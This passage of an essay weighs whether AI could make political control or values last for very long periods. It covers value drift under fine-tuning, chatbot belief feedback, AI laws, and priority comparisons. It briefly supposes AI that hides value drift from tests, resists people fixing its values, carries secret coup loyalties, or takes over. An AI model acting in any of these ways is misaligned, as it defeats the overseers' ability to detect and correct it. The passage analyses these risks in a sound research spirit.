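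The gap therefore fell from 36 points to 25, although the prompts before and after were different. If every later round of training preserved the same share of the gap, less than 3% would remain after ten rounds, but one round cannot show whether the loss would continue at that rate. The effect of early training can also reverse. A model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AI was worse than the ordinary one at first (51%) but better after the further training.

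Whether an AI model keeps its values can depend on what it is trained on next. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used an 8-billion-weight model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts and scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It scored 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness and 65.2% after fine-tuning on coding, though the rise after coding was not statistically significant. The model was small, the test had only 30 English questions, and a single AI model judged the answers. But if the pattern is general, the founders of a long-lived institution could not tell whether their AI would keep its values without knowing what it would have to learn centuries later.

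Fine-tuning a model on even harmless examples can weaken its safety training, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this is a structural property of fine-tuning. Values learned earlier in training may last better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but affects behaviour from pretraining far less.

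The most encouraging result for would-be founders is that a small amount of data can keep later training from weakening a model's safety training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained on 60,000 chemistry examples after their safety training. Attempts to trick them into harmful answers succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20–60% of the time after it. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry training kept the rate at about 2%. Models that had learned their values from the start of pretraining scored best on tests of values after the chemistry training, but they were no harder to trick than the others.

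Jagadeesh and colleagues simulated a deliberate attack by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. On three broader alignment tests, a model already trained with reinforcement learning to behave well lost 0.26 points less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a model with no reinforcement learning. They call this evidence preliminary. Given that comparison, the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the values it rewarded.

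In most of these experiments, researchers let values drift to see what would happen. A regime determined to preserve its values would test for drift and correct it. The results suggest this is feasible over one or two rounds of training, in systems far simpler than the AI that would run a government. They provide almost no evidence about whether it would work over a thousand rounds, or on an AI that notices the tests and hides its drift.

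### Competition and the last winner

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition may prevent anyone from controlling the long-run future. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming, even though early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease.

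Any of three conditions might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give a competitive advantage. States could cooperate without one, as they did to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships to reach them.

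If humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three conditions fail. Assadi gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence is then also too weak. The chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 18%. It could be higher, because a world government might fail to restrain competition or might not last. Even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth remains habitable.

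AI-enforced treaties might make cooperation easier, but checking the AI for tampering could be hard. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear-inspection software that looked sound to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could classify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, but nobody yet knows how to inspect the weights of a large AI model nearly as thoroughly as ordinary code.

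Forethought expects self-modification and the design of new minds to make values more stable, but they could also make values less stable. Digital minds that can copy and edit themselves could evolve much faster than animals, and groups that fixed their values early might lose to groups that kept adapting.

Competition may not prevent lasting control, because it can end. A group could keep adapting until it had defeated its rivals or secured borders that nobody could breach, and only then fix its values. But competition might change the group's values first. If it favoured minds that cared only about work or expansion, those values would become permanent, though perhaps nobody had wanted them at the start.

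Competition therefore gives more reason to doubt that control would last than to doubt that outcomes would. Assadi notes that competition could settle into a stable equilibrium once technology stops changing. If it reached the same equilibrium whoever was ahead at the start, r + q would be high for any difference between the early leaders, even though the equilibrium itself would last forever.

Rebellion is a separate danger, and loyal AI police and soldiers would prevent it only if nobody could turn them against their rulers. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed models to act as bad medical advisers, an ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of a model trained for good behaviour fell about half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. If the robot soldiers all ran on copies of one model, they would also share its weaknesses, so an instruction that turned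 one of them might turn the whole army.

### Surviving shocks

To have a 70% chance of lasting a million years, a regime could face a total risk of collapse of only about one in 2.8 million per year. Better forecasting and copies at distant sites might protect it from most disasters, but flaws shared by every site are harder to guard against. Suppose a regime has 100 sites, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction per century. It would almost never lose them all at once. But if a software fault also had a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of disabling every site, the regime would last about 100,000 years on average, and its chance of reaching a million years would be about one in 22,000.

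The regime could use different hardware and software at each site, so that one fault could not disable them all. But these systems might interpret the goal differently, which would threaten the second condition. No experiment comes close to measuring risks this small, so the evidence on shocks is the weakest of all.

### Wanting permanence

Forethought argues that rulers with almost any aim have a reason to keep power, and that they might consider it reckless to leave a future fascist takeover possible. It mentions that leaders have recently extended their power in Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus.

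Rulers who want to stay in power do not necessarily want to fix their values or laws. Leaders often discard constitutions that limit them, and an AI that enforced a constitution forever would restrain its founders too. People who could live for thousands of years might also want to stay free to change their minds.

A single decision could be enough to make control permanent. If each of 100 successive leaders had a 5% chance of choosing permanence, the chance that at least one would choose it is 99.4%. Some outcomes might last without such a decision. For example, if star systems are easy to defend, the first settlers might keep them.

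### Beliefs that people and chatbots reinforce

Views might also become entrenched without anyone intending it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persistent, which is narrower than a general reduction in possible futures.

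In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be how much the AI trusts each person and λ<sub>2</sub> how much each person trusts the AI. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

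(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1.

The left-hand side measures how much confidence returns after passing from the AI to the people and back once. If it is above 1, the returning confidence grows exponentially and overwhelms new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both levels of trust are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, so a large population does not necessarily cross the threshold.

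They also had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions from Reddit on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good. After many rounds of consultation, they converged near one extreme on every topic. But the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and update their views, the same model played every part, and no new evidence challenged the consensus.

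The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of users' ideas, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On the main measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

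Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why diversity dropped. For example, users may have started using the chatbot for different tasks. The study gives a reason to look for a feedback loop, but a year of data provides little evidence on how long the effects would last and cannot show that a loss of diversity is permanent.

### How the conditions combine

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that they all held would be 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. It would be about 59% if each had a 90% chance, and about 3% if each had a 50% chance.

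The conditions are probably not independent. AI that reliably kept its goal would also make rebellion less likely and help a regime prepare for shocks. The table shows how much this could matter if each condition still has a 70% chance overall.

| How the conditions are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| An even chance of a favourable world, where each has a 95% chance, or an unfavourable one, where each has a 45% chance | 40% |
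| All hold or all fail together | 70% |

Meeting some conditions may instead make others harder to meet. A regime that stopped its AI from learning might protect its goal but fall behind its rivals. One that spread across many star systems might survive any disaster but split into competing groups. Such conflicts could lower the chance to less than 17%.

These percentages are only illustrations, and they apply to one group's deliberate attempt at lasting control. The future could also become fixed if misaligned AI took over or competition reached a stable equilibrium. But a 70% chance of surviving shocks for a century is a much weaker claim than a 70% chance of surviving them for a million years. If all the figures referred to a million years, a 17% chance would mean at least 170,000 expected years of control. At 10% for each condition, the chance would be one in 100,000, and the first million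 years would contribute only about ten expected years.

### What past regimes can show

Every regime that has sought permanence either ended or is too recent to judge. This is good evidence that lasting control is difficult without advanced AI, but weaker evidence about control with it, because both sides of the debate expect regimes without AI to fail. They disagree about whether AI would remove nearly all the causes of failure or leave some that nobody has listed.

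Even a few remaining causes of failure would limit how long a regime built on AI lasts. Suppose regimes have historically had a 5% chance of ending each year, and AI removes the causes of 95% of those failures. The risk would fall to 0.25% a year, and regimes would last 400 years on average. For them to last a million years on average, AI would have to prevent all but one in 50,000 of those failures. Only several hundred national constitutions are on record, which is too few to show that the remaining causes would be that rare, even if we could explain every failure perfectly. The records can't rule it out either, because AI may make regimes safer in ways that no earlier ruler could.

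Confidence that control built on AI would last should rise if large models keep their values through many rounds of unrelated training, especially if each round erodes those values less than the one before. It should also rise if copies of a model with very different experiences still give the same answers about unfamiliar cases, or if rival countries verify each other's military AI. Confidence should fall if repairs work for only a few rounds, if trailing countries keep catching up with the leader in AI, or if governments that could entrench themselves regularly choose expiry dates and elections instead.

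A randomised trial could test the feedback between people and chatbots more directly. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that changes what a chatbot tells some users. The case for entrenchment would be much stronger if those users' opinions became more alike and stayed that way for years after the extension was removed. If their differences soon returned, the effect would look more temporary.

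## What follows for AI decisions being made now

Companies and governments are already deciding how to train, release and regulate AI without good evidence about how long control based on AI would last. The five views have different implications for these decisions.

Someone who thinks the effects of present actions fade or cancel out would set AI priorities by what can be achieved in the next few decades. They would put cyberattacks, lost jobs and engineered diseases first, and consider the far future mainly where AI might cause human extinction. Someone who expects AI to make lasting control possible would worry most about who commands the first very powerful systems and what goals those systems have, because nobody may be able to correct a mistake.

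Research on path dependence is most useful for deciding when to act. An action is most likely to have a lasting effect if it comes before people have committed to one of several similar options. This would apply, for example, to choosing a shared method for checking whether countries keep their agreements about AI, since each country that adopts a method makes it more useful to the rest.

The historical studies suggest that AI could have effects that last for centuries even if nobody tries to preserve them. If fraud with AI-generated voices made people in one country mistrust strangers, their great-grandchildren might still mistrust strangers too. But the measured effects of past events are small and uncertain, and nobody has a method for predicting which policies would have good long-run effects.

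Philosophers who defend cluelessness would reject all of these rankings as guides to what does the most good overall. Work to prevent an AI takeover might also speed up AI development or strengthen one government against another, and these philosophers see no principled way to add up such effects. Someone who agrees with them can still work on AI safety for the sake of people alive now.

### Survival and the quality of the future

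Longtermists disagree about whether to focus on preventing catastrophe or on improving the future if humanity avoids one. MacAskill compares the two using rough numbers close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction, an AI takeover or a similar near-total loss this century, and that if it does, the future will on average be worth 10% of the best one people could feasibly reach.

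Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The 10% figure depends on contested moral judgements about how rare very good futures are. If surviving futures were worth 80% of the best one, the two gains would be equal, and above 80% the gain from survival would be larger.

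Nobody can fully solve either problem, so it matters how much progress a given effort makes. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his argument, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. On his numbers, work on quality could be 36 times less effective at closing its gap and still do as much good. A difference that large is plausible, because forecasters have no record of judging which institutions would make a society better in 500 years, whereas an engineer can calculate whether an asteroid will miss Earth.

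### Whether another civilisation would replace ours

Preventing extinction is also worth less if another civilisation would take humanity's place. Forethought estimates that this might remove 75% of the value, assuming the replacement would be as good as a human civilisation. If another species on Earth and aliens each have an independent 50% chance of replacing humanity, preventing extinction makes a long-run difference only in the 25% of cases where neither would.

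In general, if p is the chance of a replacement and k is its value relative to a human civilisation, the fraction of the apparent value that remains is

1 − pk.

If there were a 75% chance that something would replace humanity after extinction, and the replacement were half as good as humanity, preventing extinction would have 62.5% of the value it would have with no replacement. At the same 75% chance, a replacement more than a third better than humanity would make preventing extinction harmful in the long run.

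Both inputs are open to doubt. As far as anyone knows, a species that could build a civilisation has evolved only once on Earth, and nobody has observed an alien one. MacAskill acknowledges that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation were only 10%, p would fall to 55%, and preventing extinction would keep 45% of its value instead of 25%.

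A replacement might also arrive very late. If humanity's future were confined to Earth, which has about a billion habitable years left, a gap of 200 million years would waste a fifth of that time. The assumption that k equals 1 is another weak point, because it relies on the principle of indifference, which does not help in cases of complex cluelessness. None of this affects the interests of the eight billion people whom extinction would kill.

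An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation and might keep aliens out, so preventing a takeover has long-run value only if that civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill thinks it would be, but argues that someone who accepts this judgement has no strong reason to refuse a similar one comparing a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. One reply is that human-led futures resemble each other far more than they resemble AI-led ones. MacAskill answers that human-led futures probably still differ enormously in value.

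### State laws on frontier AI

It is hard for one decision to score well on significance, persistence and contingency, as three American state laws show.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first for any state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

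The laws overlap, so each changes less than it appears to. New York's requirement to publish a framework adds little for a company that already publishes one for California, and the main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. The Illinois audits are the most distinctive requirement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes legislation that would go further by requiring outside testing, as well as risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model or use it internally.

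AI laws will probably lose their effect much faster than the state policies in the study of close referendums. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that new technology or a federal law makes a given AI law irrelevant, and a 20% chance that similar rules would have arrived anyway. The law then adds a total of 3.3 years of benefit, compared with about 111 years at the average rates implied by the referendums.

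Those few years could still matter if they include the development of very powerful AI. On the same assumptions, 55% of the difference would remain after two years. If an incident report or a whistleblower's warning prevented a catastrophe during that time, the benefit could outlast the law.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI can change its rules for AI behaviour much faster than a state can change a law. Its Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

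In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute limits and essentially the same order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI added a section instructing models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz regrets that it removed passages on loving humanity and being curious, which the company had treated as guidance on style.

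The direct effect of the new wording will probably be short-lived, because OpenAI often revises the document and replaces its models. The wording changes behaviour only through training, and according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec.

The revision could have a longer effect if later models inherit the behaviour, or if other companies and regulators copy the rules. The section on oversight is the strongest candidate for a lasting effect, because AI that accepts correction lets people repair other mistakes. But other developers also want AI that they can correct, so OpenAI might soon have adopted something similar without this revision. Such AI also gives great power to whoever corrects it, which is dangerous if that person wants to rule permanently.

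MacAskill would like advanced AI to have good, reflective values of its own as well. Such an AI might refuse to help a dictator, but if its values were subtly wrong, it might also resist people who tried to fix them. The value of writing good principles into AI today therefore depends on whether people can still revise them later.

### A six-week training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

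The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of Anthropic postponing one training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

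Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up through a period of rapid AI progress would delay the company's full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by about four months. During each wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

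The value of a short delay depends on what people do with it. If each extra year of preparation reduced the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points, a delay of two and a half days would reduce it by about 0.014 percentage points, and a delay of 126 days by about 0.7. Even the smaller reduction is large when the whole future is at stake, but both depend on researchers using the days well and on no less careful developer taking the lead.

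The security work may matter more than the lost days, because stolen weights could quickly give another group the same capabilities. The delay might also set a precedent. Amodei says rivals often become more interested in copying a responsible practice when it helps Anthropic attract staff. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected the company might simply have finished training some models and be moving on to the next stage. If so, the delay would have happened anyway and had almost no effect.

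Critics want a much longer slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when they ought to stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

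Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example of why a company might refuse to stop alone. If it thinks the AI transition has an 80% chance of going well under its own leadership and a 60% chance under a rival's, it would expect dropping out to make a good outcome less likely. This reasoning depends on the company judging itself fairly, and a rival could make the same argument for itself.

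### Limits on concentrated power

MacAskill's recommendations in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) begin with preventing autocracy, though he warns that nobody has examined his suggestions in depth and that many may be mistaken. He draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help a small group seize power. An army's AI could be loyal to one leader rather than the state. AI could have secret loyalties that inspectors fail to find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that could plan a coup.

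Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, then test whether it does. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch oversee it. Companies could restrict even their senior executives' access to the most powerful systems.

Such rules can matter for a thousand years even if they last only through the period in which a group could use a temporary advantage in AI to take permanent control. Some would probably appear anyway, since armies and companies have their own reasons to fear sabotage. Rules that restrain the people in charge are less likely to appear without outside pressure, so campaigning for them may make more difference. They would also be valuable within a few years, because a coup would harm people even if the new regime soon collapsed.

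Measures meant to protect democracy can also concentrate power. MacAskill suggests that a large lead in AI could let a democratic country slow down at the most dangerous moment. But the same lead could let it dominate the world and then become autocratic, because leaders with AI workers and soldiers would depend less on their citizens. He therefore prefers arrangements that divide power within the leading country or among the members of a coalition. Allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could keep some bargaining power because they help make advanced chips.

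### Temporary commitments and rules for space

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, which is also the median lifespan of the national constitutions that Elkins and colleagues studied. A more recent model is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

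If old policies survive mainly because public attention moves on, an expiry date addresses the cause by forcing people to reconsider them. It works less well when power shifts before the renewal, because a country that gained a decisive lead in AI during an interim agreement could dictate the permanent one. Twenty years may also be far too long if AI speeds up technological change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have performed a set amount of computation.

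Expiry dates suit decisions on questions people know little about, such as what rights to give AI systems and how to divide resources in space. How those resources are divided matters even before anyone reaches another star, because the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of that energy could outgrow every rival without a war.

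Countries could ban large claims on space resources or require international approval for them. The rules could take effect only if the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also suggests a clause in new space laws requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because most officials consider such travel a remote possibility.

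A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, objects that space governance has so far been very hard to make progress on. A country with a decisive lead could also ignore a treaty signed decades earlier. A space treaty could have a larger and longer-lasting effect than a state AI law, but the chance that today's wording affects the outcome may be tiny, and most of the benefit would come too late to help anyone now alive.

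### A worked comparison

A donor can give $10 million to either a project to prevent engineered pandemics or a campaign for limits on AI-assisted power grabs. All the figures in the table are invented except two. The loss from extinction is 25%, after a 75% discount for replacement civilisations. The chance of lasting control is 17%, which assumes five independent conditions that each have a 70% chance of holding. A power grab that does not last counts as no loss to the far future.

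| Input | Pandemic project | Campaign against power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of the event | 1 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Share of this reduction that nobody else would achieve | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the harm would last | 100% | 17% |
| Share of the future's value lost if it did | 25% | 50% |
| Expected gain, in billionths of the future's value | 125 | 170 |

The campaign's gain is 36% larger than the pandemic project's. This result is most sensitive to the chance that control would last, which requires all five conditions to hold. If each condition had a 65% chance instead of 70%, the chance of all five holding would be 11.6%, and the campaign's gain would fall to 116, less than the pandemic project's. No experiment or historical record can show whether the chance of each condition is 65% or 70%.

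Dropping the replacement argument also reverses the ranking. Extinction would then mean losing the whole future, so the pandemic project's gain would rise to 500, almost three times the campaign's. The ranking also reverses if the campaign reduces the chance of a power grab by less than about 2.9 in a million, and estimates of a campaign's effect are rarely that precise.

Counting only people alive today also favours the pandemic project. In a population of eight billion, it would save 4,000 lives in expectation at $2,500 each, less than the $4,500 per life assumed earlier for bed nets. The campaign would spare 16,000 people in expectation from a worldwide power grab. If sparing one person is worth a tenth as much as saving a life, the campaign's cost is equivalent to $6,250 per life saved.

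On these figures, the donor could support the pandemic project without relying on the far future, which avoids the charge of fanaticism. But this assumes that $10 million buys a one-in-a-million reduction. If Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic figure for extinction research is right, the reduction would be five million times smaller, and the project would save less than a thousandth of a life among people alive today.

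### How AGI forecasts change the value of acting now

Forecasts of advanced AI now range from next year to the middle of the century. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

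Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, assuming it happens before 2100. The survey ran in April and May, before much of the year's progress.

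The short forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. They barely changed their forecasts in August, but three months later they shortened them sharply, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already making Anthropic's research progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by then at less than 4%. A plan that works only if AI arrives in a particular year is therefore risky.

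The date matters partly because it determines how long an action's effect has to last. To influence how people first use very powerful AI, the effect has to last only until then. The table assumes that the effect fades at a steady rate before that date.

| Type of action | Assumed rate of fading | Difference left if powerful AI arrives in 1 year | Difference left if it arrives in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
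| General state law | 1.4% a year | 99% | 76% |
| AI-specific law | 30% a year | 74% | 0.2% |
| Wording of a company's AI rules | 100% a year | 37% | effectively none |

The first rate matches the referendum data over the first 50 years, and the other two are guesses. With a short forecast, even fragile actions can matter, such as a company's choices about how to train and protect its next model. With a long forecast, training specialists, building institutions and studying alignment make more sense.

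Slow actions also look less useful if the forecast is short. The Illinois audits start in 2028, which may be after AI has automated most AI research. A new international institution could take a decade to build. Someone unsure when that automation will happen could support both fast and slow measures, after checking that the fast ones don't block the slow ones. For example, an emergency law that gives one agency control over all advanced AI might help in 2027 but make a more balanced arrangement impossible by 2037.

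### When to wait

Waiting is valuable when people are likely to learn more and the choice will still be open. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of choosing well if it sets permanent rights for AI systems now, and an 80% chance if it waits for ten years of research. If others settle the question first, they have a 50% chance of choosing well. Waiting is better if the chance that others settle it first is below two-thirds.

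Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon raise that chance, which makes a ten-year wait less attractive but doesn't make a permanent decision wiser. The government could adopt a rule that expires after a few years, which would protect AI systems in the meantime if they can suffer. It would still have to guard against groups that benefit from the rule campaigning to keep it after better evidence appears.

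Slowing AI development could give people more time for many such decisions at once. MacAskill notes that the United States and China each have a reason to speed ahead if they expect the other to do so, and that improvements in software would be hard to limit by law. But he thinks most leaders would fear an economy that doubled every six months, and that each country would probably detect the other's acceleration. They could therefore build trust gradually, for example by limiting how many power stations they build each year and checking that the other does the same.

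There is little to gain from delaying some measures. Protecting model weights makes cyberattacks with stolen AI less likely, and reporting incidents helps other developers fix similar faults. Preparing for pandemics saves lives even if no pandemic would have caused extinction. These benefits arrive within years or decades, and people can usually change measures that work badly.

Delay is much more valuable for permanent choices about which values to build into AI, who should govern it and who owns the stars. A mistake in any of these choices could benefit the people best able to prevent its correction. For instance, a government could train AI to defend its official morality, and later citizens who wanted to change that morality would first have to persuade or overcome the AI.
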